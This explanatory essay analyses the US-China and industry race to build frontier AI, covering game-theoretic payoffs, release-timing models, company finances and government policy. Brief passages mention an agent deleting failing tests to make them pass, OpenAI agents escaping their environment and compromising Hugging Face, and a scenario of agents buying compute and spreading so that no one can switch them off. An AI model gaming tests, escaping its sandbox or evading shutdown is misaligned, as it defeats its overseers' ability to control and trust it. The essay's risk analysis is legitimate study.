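# The race to build frontier AI, and whether a hard takeoff would leave every participant worse off

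## The two claims and the ideas they rest on

Several companies, backed by two governments, are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems of their time. People call this competition a race because each participant expects to gain from reaching the next level of capability first. Many of those involved also say they would slow down if their rivals did. Two claims about the race are easy to confuse. The *acceleration claim* is that competition pushes development toward a hard takeoff, a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days to months, too fast for rivals or institutions to respond. The *harm claim* is that a developer who gets there first by hurrying would lose along with everyone else.

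In late 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi daily Amar Ujala, counts 12 models released by these four between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 over the year to that point. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese laboratories. Among the best known are DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), and all of them trail the American four on the benchmark index cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The United States government restricts Chinese firms' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in other Asian countries. China's government also shapes the race. Brookings' *China is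 running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers race along "other axes of progress" because of Beijing's policy focus and constraints on the industry. Customers and investors determine which developers can afford to continue, and investors watch relative standing closely. When the little-known DeepSeek broke through in early 2025, US technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value (Gul, 2026).

### What the terms mean

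Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, since it can't draft a contract or debug a payroll system. A single system that did all three as well as a good professional would be a candidate. Definitions differ, which makes announcements of AGI hard to judge. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, published by Axios in September 2026, reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and that the company's leaders were by then openly talking about AGI's arrival. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. An AGI could replace one member of a research team, while a superintelligence could work much faster and better than the whole team.

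Takeoff is the passage from the one to the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished a slow takeoff (decades or centuries), a moderate one (months or years) and a fast one (minutes to days), according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book. Here, a hard takeoff covers his fast case and the quickest part of his moderate one, and a gradual takeoff is anything slower. The difference matters most to whoever is behind. During a ten-year takeoff, a rival six months behind has many chances to catch up, and a legislature has time to pass a law, see it fail and amend it. A six-week takeoff would be over months before that rival reached the starting point.

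Bostrom's account of the speed rests on a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If 100 researchers work on a system and AI contributes the equivalent of 100 more, progress doubles, provided the remaining problems are no harder than the earlier ones. If the remaining problems are twice as hard, progress continues at the same rate. Bostrom expected a "crossover", the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. Recursive self-improvement could then begin, with AI doing the research that produces better AI, which does that research faster.

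*Superintelligence 6* uses Google search to illustrate how far ordinary tools are from that point. If Google made its search 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement would arrive only that much sooner. The guide also expresses doubt about Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff, mainly about the inference that rapid progress means the crossover is near.

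Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI agent to make a piece of software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests that fail, it has followed the instruction but defeated its purpose. This is a failure of alignment, though a harmless one if the programmer notices and restores the tests. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident fell short of loss of control because OpenAI could still pause parts of its development afterwards. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described something closer to it, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and no operator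 can switch them off.

### How either claim can be true alone

If alignment turns out to be easy, rivalry could still produce a hard takeoff, but the winner would gain enormously, so the acceleration claim would be true and the harm claim false. It is also possible for only the harm claim to be true. A state programme with no competitor might hurry because its leaders want cures for their own diseases, skip the tests that would have exposed a flaw, and lose control of what it builds. The harm would then come from haste without any race. Because the harm claim is conditional on a hard takeoff, it could be correct even if competition spreads ability so evenly among developers that no hard takeoff ever happens.

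Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. Their effort doesn't show what the prizes reward. She also imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse inside first, while nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. This analogy can't settle whether the race will bring benefit or harm, but it does show why a count of model releases, however high, neither supports nor weakens the harm claim.

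Insiders' warnings often combine the acceleration claim with the harm claim. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These personal judgements carry some weight because both people were well placed to make them, but the 10% figure is not based on measurement.

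### Payoffs, equilibria and costs to others

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, supplies a way to ask whether racing serves the racers. A payoff is a number for how much a participant values an outcome, with everything it cares about included: profit, prestige, national security, survival. Take two developers who can each go slow or hurry. If both go slow, each gets 6. If both hurry, each gets 2. If only one hurries, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. (These numbers, like the others below, are only illustrations.)

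A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Here the only one is for both developers to hurry. Hurrying gives a developer 2 rather than 1 if its rival hurries, and 8 rather than 6 if its rival goes slow. So both hurry and get 2, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both went slow. If hurrying alone gave 5 instead of 8, going slow together would be an equilibrium too.

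An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one making the choice. Suppose a hurried release earns its developer 5 units but adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which every party in the world would lose 100 units. The developer's expected loss is 1 unit, so it comes out 4 units ahead in expectation. Every other party also has an expected loss of 1 unit, which the developer doesn't count. If ten developers reason this way, the chance of catastrophe rises by roughly ten points, and each developer gains 5 units but has an expected loss of 10. Each release benefits the developer that makes it, yet all ten developers are 5 units worse off in expectation than if none had hurried. *Superintelligence 28*, a later guide from the same reading group, compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource profits by neglecting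 it while everyone shares the damage.

### Worse off than what?

The ten developers were worse off than if all of them had held back. That comparison uses one possible baseline. "Worse off" means little without a baseline, and three baselines matter here.

- **Slower together:** the outcome is worse than if all developers had gone slower.
- **Never built:** it is worse than if nobody had built the technology.
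- **Rival won:** it is worse for a developer than if it had stood aside and let a rival win.

The table shows one developer's payoff under three assumptions about the shared hazard, which is the risk that any one participant causes a catastrophe that harms them all.

| Outcome | Mild hazard | Severe hazard | Severe hazard that shrinks when one developer stands aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go slower | 6 | 6 | 6 |
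| Nobody builds it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer stands aside, rival wins | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Both hurry | 2 | −3 | −3 |

With a mild hazard, joint haste leaves the developer worse off only by comparison with "slower together". With a severe hazard, the developer is also worse off than if nobody had built the technology, but it still hurries because hurrying yields −3 and stepping back alone yields −4. The developer is worse off than under "rival won" only in the last column. Joint haste is no longer a Nash equilibrium there, because the developer gains 2 units by stepping back on its own.

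"Rival won" is thus the comparison that would give a developer a selfish reason to stop alone, and it is the hardest to establish. If the rival would hurry just as much, the danger is unchanged, and the developer only gives up whatever it would gain by arriving first. Stopping helps if the rival then takes more care, or if fewer hurried projects mean fewer chances of disaster. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats a rival's win as the worse outcome. If China were to pull ahead on AI, he said in September 2026, "then nothing else matters". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress, but he too worries about losing to a rival. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he limits any slowdown among democracies to the lead that US companies hold over China.

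Arguments against racing support different comparisons, so accepting one doesn't commit a reader to the others. Models in which developers trade safety for speed mostly support "slower together". So does *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on a race between states. It argues that the assumptions that would motivate such a race also make it extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. Arguments that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence also support "never built", if the probability of catastrophe is high enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds dangers that remain after alignment succeeds. If an aligned AGI gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, anyone who got hold of it could use it to take over the world, even if they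 hadn't won the race to build it.

### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, described the takeoff long before the race began. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965) opened by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, which is an argument for haste that doesn't depend on competition. Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

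Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. He also found that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note links a race to a disaster for everyone in it, but contains no argument for that link.

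In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that if several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. *Superintelligence 28* corrects the simplest version of this argument. If precautions were purely a disadvantage, no team would take any, even without competitors. But precautions also affect the world the winner will live in, so a team may well accept a lower chance of winning in return for a more valuable world if it wins. Competition would then produce less safety than the teams want, but not necessarily none. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had formally modelled this trade-off between safety and the chance of winning in 2013. In the same guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage questions whether safety and speed conflict at all. Customers might reward careful companies, and systems that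 work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It classes the race as an "environmental/structural" cause because competitive pressure leads developers to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in no one's best interest, so things can go badly without any developer being malicious or incompetent. Much of the harm it attributes to the race could also build up gradually, through automated warfare, mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI systems. Its case is therefore mainly a "slower together" argument, which would hold even without a hard takeoff.

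## Why companies speed up: customers, investors and rivals

A developer that releases a better model wins paying customers, which persuades investors that more will follow. The developer spends the investors' money on computing power to train the next model. Its rivals are doing the same, so a company that falls behind at one step has less to spend at the next. Competition speeds up development to the extent that being early is an advantage at each step, and based on the figures for 2026, that advantage appears to be larger at some steps than at others.

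### From one model to the next

The leading AI model is usually overtaken within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

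If a developer has a model good enough to take first place but delays it four weeks for extra tests, it loses more than half of a typical stay at the top, assuming its rivals keep to their own release dates. Time at the top is also worth less than it used to be, because each new leader now beats the last by a smaller margin. The advantage over everyone else ends soon afterwards. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

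Some customers switch quickly to whichever company has the leading model. OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September. It then fell back to the mid-30s, and the follow-up model, GPT-6.2, had a cool reception. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a partisan account of a Wall Street Journal report, and are based on data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. Its users can switch far more easily than a bank that has built one model into its own systems, so the swings probably exaggerate how quickly the whole market moves. OpenAI's total revenue was steadier, running at about $50 billion a year at the end of both September and November, although that left it nearly 20% below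 its target for the quarter.

Price matters as well as capability. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes OpenAI's autumn recovery to aggressive price cuts, AI agents and better models.

Over a longer period, revenue has changed a lot. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. By November Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to a company filing cited in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The two companies' totals aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains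 in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Partners' sales reportedly explain why OpenAI's annual rate turned out to be about $50 billion rather than the $70 billion given in press reports in September.

Anthropic started far behind and overtook the leader, so the cycle does not guarantee that whoever is ahead stays ahead. The market is also growing so fast that a company can lose share and still sell more every month, which makes coming second less damaging. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined annual revenue rate grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

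### Capital and the bills that follow

OpenAI faces the most direct pressure from investors because it spends more than it earns. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Investors will cover the difference only if they expect growth, and OpenAI has told them that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. At the end of October, after the lower revenue figure became public, OpenAI cut its funding round by $10 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, Freedom Bunker reports. It has also put off selling shares to the public until 2027.

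Anthropic is under less immediate pressure. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its own initial public offering (IPO) in October 2026, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. He also notes that a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company, so new shareholders couldn't vote them out for being too careful.

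The pressure on Anthropic comes more from its bills for computing power. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Estimates of its total commitments range from at least $518 billion (PYMNTS) to roughly $800 billion (thezvi). Freedom Bunker puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash or even in default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

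Once signed, these contracts make it expensive to slow down. When SpaceXAI has delivered all the agreed capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic stopped training for three months, it would still owe that one supplier about $9.3 billion. Some of that money wouldn't be wasted, because Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers of its existing models. But it signed the contracts expecting to grow, and growth depends on new models.

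Computing power matters because developers have relied on more of it to build better models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation used to train the most powerful models grew about tenfold a year for a decade. If costs rise faster than the market grows, the market can support fewer and fewer frontier developers. A company in second or third place then has reason to fear that it won't be able to afford the next round of training, which is a stronger motive to hurry than seven weeks of extra sales.

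### What buyers can see

A programmer can find out in an afternoon whether a new model fixes bugs that the old one couldn't, but ordinary use wouldn't show her whether its chance of contributing to a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Even if she knew, most of the harm would fall on other people. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, identifies both problems, poor information and externalities, in consumer markets.

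A worried buyer gains little by acting alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the riskier model is worth $300 a year more to the programmer, and refusing it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by one in a trillion. If she values escaping such a catastrophe at $10 million, her refusal is worth a thousandth of a cent to her. She therefore buys the riskier model, even though her refusal would be worth $80,000 in total to 8 billion people who each value escape as highly.

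As a citizen, the programmer may want something quite different. CNAS cites a March 2026 poll in which 57% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, while 34% thought the opposite. In another poll that month, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 7% expected it to increase them. Many of these people presumably use AI anyway, which is consistent with their concern because a law that restrained every developer could cost the programmer the same $300 a year but reduce her risk much more. However, respondents don't have to give anything up to express concern, so the polls don't show how much convenience they would sacrifice.

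They don't show that people want slower development either. Neither question was about speed, and someone who thinks the risks outweigh the benefits might still want the United States to move quickly because of China. Apart from local fights over data centres, such opinions have so far put little pressure on the companies. CNAS points out that Americans have held mostly negative views of social media companies for several years without getting much new regulation.

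### When companies release early and when they wait

Choi and colleagues model how competition affects when companies release AI products. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release it in the first period, or spend that period testing and then decide whether to release it. A company that has the market to itself earns one unit of profit per period from a safe product. An unsafe product causes an accident, for which the company pays a liability L, while society as a whole loses D, which is at least as large as L.

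Releasing a product early reveals whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the company withdraws it after one period of harm. Tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they may miss a flaw in an unsafe one. The two products' risks can be correlated, because developers use similar methods to build similar systems. If only one company releases early and its product proves safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep a share k of the market, more than half, when the other enters.

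The interesting cases are those in which an untested release would lose money on average over a single period. If λ is the chance that a product is unsafe, this means that (1 − λ) − λL is negative. When tests are perfect, the companies then earn most if both of them wait, since an early release would tell them nothing that a test couldn't. But each can gain by going first:

gain from going first = weight of second-period profit × chance that both products are safe × (k − ½)

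If this gain is larger than the expected loss in the first period, each company releases early whatever the other does. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, each releases early only if it expects the other to, because two companies that release together split the market and each bears only half the loss. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait.

The table applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to one example. Each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between them is 0.5, liability equals one period's profit, tests are perfect and both periods count equally. The payoffs are for one company, on a scale where one period's monopoly profit from a safe product is 100.

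| First mover's later share | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 28.5 | Both wait |
| 60% | 30.2 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 26.7 | Both wait or both release early |
| 70% | 30.2 | 28.2 | 33.3 | 23.1 | Both release early |

In the bottom row, each company ends up with 28.2 when both could have had 30.2. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the middle row, fear of missing out is enough to produce the same result, since a company that expects its rival to go early does better by going early too. The 52% is so high because the liability in the example is modest. If an accident cost the company 99 times a period's profit, an accident chance just above 1% would make an untested release lose money on average. A higher correlation also makes a race to the bottom more likely here, because a company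 with a safe product is then more likely to face a safe rival in the second period, and a head start is profitable in that case.

Weak tests can have the opposite effect. When two products share all their flaws, a company can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose that each product has a 59% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe products and the first mover keeps 60% of the market, with liability and the weight of the two periods as before. If both companies release early, each gets 11.5. If both wait, each gets 9.9. If only one releases early, it gets 6.6 and its rival gets 16.4. Each company does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so competition makes both release later than they would if they decided together. The delay may benefit outsiders, because the companies' profits leave out most of the damage that an accident would do.

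The real market's resemblance to the table or to this second case depends largely on how much of its lead a first mover keeps. The OpenRouter figures suggest that it keeps little, at least where switching is easy: OpenAI's share fell by more than 20 percentage points within about three months of GPT-6's release. If k is close to one half, a company gains almost nothing in this model by releasing early. Developers still hurry, perhaps because they expect leads to last longer in future. Choi and colleagues list reasons why they might: data from users improves a product, a company's own AI can speed up its research, and customers will find it harder to leave an agent that has learned their habits. Fear of missing out may also drive developers, even without a large advantage to justify it.

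The model only partly supports the acceleration claim. It covers the release of existing products, and a company might release early without training its next AI system any faster. It leaves out spending on safety. It also assumes that harm stops once a company withdraws its product, which would be false for a system that had escaped human control.

### What companies have done under pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The reasoning it later gave investors resembles the bottom row of the table, where a company that waits alone does worst. According to thezvi's account of the October filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies to do the same, but thinks a slowdown makes sense only if the whole industry slows down. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless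 it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures and may create risks that its own precautions can't remove.

Competition from rivals is a real reason to speed up, because a careless company can hurt a careful one. It is also a convenient reason for a company that wants to sell shares, and every developer can give it about the others. A developer can give this reason and still ask for a common limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer, Axios reported. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts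 to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

Every week of testing delays a release, so testing is an obvious place to save time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted by CNAS, notes that competition may force companies to trade off faster releases against investment in reducing risk. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in his resignation letter that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (cited by Choi and colleagues).

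These statements are evidence of pressure, but they don't measure lost testing time. That would require comparing the days a company spent testing one model with the days it spent testing the next. The filing in particular needs careful reading because companies routinely list every risk they can think of before they sell shares, as IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the same article, David Hsu of the Wharton School finds it less routine that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

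### Liability, reputation and business customers

Some commercial pressure encourages caution. iXBT cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company now gets most of its revenue from businesses. CNAS expects business and government buyers to be more averse to risk than consumers. A company that uses an AI agent to handle its payroll will pay for one that doesn't make up salary figures, and it may leave a supplier whose agent does. This rewards safety that protects the buyer, but a bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger design a weapon, because the bank would bear only a small part of the harm.

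Liability could make the developer bear more of that harm. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the right amount is L = D / (1 + C), where D is the harm to society from an accident and C is the benefit to consumers from a safe product, both measured as multiples of the company's profit. If an accident would cost society 1,000 times that profit and consumers gain four times as much as the company, liability should be 200 times the profit. Companies deciding together would then choose what is best for society. Liability doesn't stop them from racing each other, so Choi and colleagues also recommend weakening first-mover advantages (for instance, through public support for open models) or regulating releases directly.

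Liability also has practical limits. Anthropic warns investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, but CNAS wants legislators to clarify in advance who would be liable, because otherwise courts will have to decide after an accident. Liability works best for harms that a developer could survive, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Even $131 billion would cover only a small part of a disaster that cost several trillion dollars, and nobody could collect damages for human extinction.

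Reputation has a similar weakness. Anthropic tells investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, which gives it a reason to be careful. It also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation across the whole industry. Much of the damage would then fall on others, so the fear of it would do less to restrain a careless company. Developers did pause some of their work after the incidents of 2026, so these concerns can affect their decisions.

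Customers can hold a developer to account only for the models they buy. CNAS warns that companies may increasingly use AI internally, where outsiders can't see it and governments have a harder time managing misuse and misalignment. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would still have rivals, but no customer would be there to complain if that model was unreliable.

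## Why governments speed up: the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments control things that companies need in order to develop AI quickly, such as advanced chips and permission to sell, though neither government sets release dates for models. Both also have a motive for speed that customers and investors lack: each fears what the other could do with a lead in AI.

### The security dilemma

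Imagine two neighbouring states that want only to be safe. One buys tanks in case the other attacks. The other can't tell what the tanks are for, so it buys some too. The first state now faces more tanks, so it buys more itself. Both have spent money and neither is safer. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the weapons for each look alike, because a state that wants only to defend itself then has no way to show it.

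Frontier AI is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Armies also use the same models that companies sell for office work. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the American military's Maven system, which runs partly on Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a Maven team of 20 people matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

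American officials see such systems as a national strength that they must protect. China trails the United States "substantially", Bessent said in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), and he wants to keep it that way. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, sees a danger in the same products. In a September 2026 article, he named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and turn them into weapons, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026). He also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. China's top leaders have called for faster AI development, and each Chinese advance gives Washington a new reason to worry about its lead. Volz and Metz report in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) that both governments see the race as decisive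 for military, technological and economic advantage.

### The missile gap

A state can set off this cycle even if it is wrong about its rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. An American intelligence estimate from early 1960 projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap".

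In September 1961, intelligence analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 land-based missiles by the late 1960s. The Soviet Union, which was actually behind, expanded its own force until it overtook the American total around 1970.

Washington is less likely to make the same mistake about Chinese AI, because anyone can download and test many of the leading Chinese models. Intentions are much harder to observe, so if American officials are wrong today, they are more likely to be wrong about what Beijing is trying to build than about what Chinese models can do.

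### American policy

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens with a statement by President Trump. He calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, on the grounds that competitors are racing too. Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump's November order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), added a government programme of AI-assisted science and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

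Fear of foreign rivals can slow American AI companies as well as speed them up. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) attributed American leadership to the industry's talent and to the refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The same order asks companies to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The ban lasted 18 days.

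Washington also tries to slow China down, mainly by restricting its access to chips. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and since December 2024 American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. But Chinese firms have found ways around the controls. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. The biggest workaround is renting chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore.

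Some of the gaps are deliberate. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, and the licensing arrangement was still in force after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, TNW reported. The approval is hard to reconcile with the government's view that its lead is vital. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", yet in office he pushed for looser limits on Nvidia's foreign sales.

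In September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing AI development, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that month, he promised never to "stifle" the technology and said that the race would have no second place. He was also reluctant to cooperate much with China because, he said, America was leading. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked (Mint, *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

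On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents. But Clayton has already told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

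### What Beijing is trying to win

China's published plans are mostly about using AI, although the State Council's 2017 development plan also aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's August 2025 guideline for the "AI Plus" initiative sets a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets without building AGI. In written testimony for a House committee hearing, the China analyst Kyle Chan concluded that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI. He wrote that they want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that the army and security agencies have long wanted it too.

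Some Chinese companies aim higher. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was working towards AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at the company's conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. These aims resemble those of American executives, though a chief executive addressing customers and investors has reason to sound ambitious.

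Beijing's conduct shows its priorities better than its plans do. It lets companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which would be strange if it thought those models were about to decide the balance of world power. When the United States offered H200 chips, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect the domestic chip industry. A government racing to build superintelligence would presumably have taken them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the approach as "fast follow", which means spending about ten years catching up in chip production and accepting weaker models in the meantime.

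The same conduct has other explanations. Chinese companies may give models away because they can't charge American prices for them. China could be turning down foreign chips, and accepting a short-term loss, to prepare for a longer race with a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, which Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) presents as evidence that China wants home-grown AI. China could also have a secret state project, but it would have to take scarce chips from companies that already complain of a shortage.

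On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is aiming for wide use of AI rather than AGI, which is the goal of a few companies. Chinese officials also call for caution. Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, has said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China. This is weak evidence of restraint, since a country that is behind would benefit if the leader slowed down.

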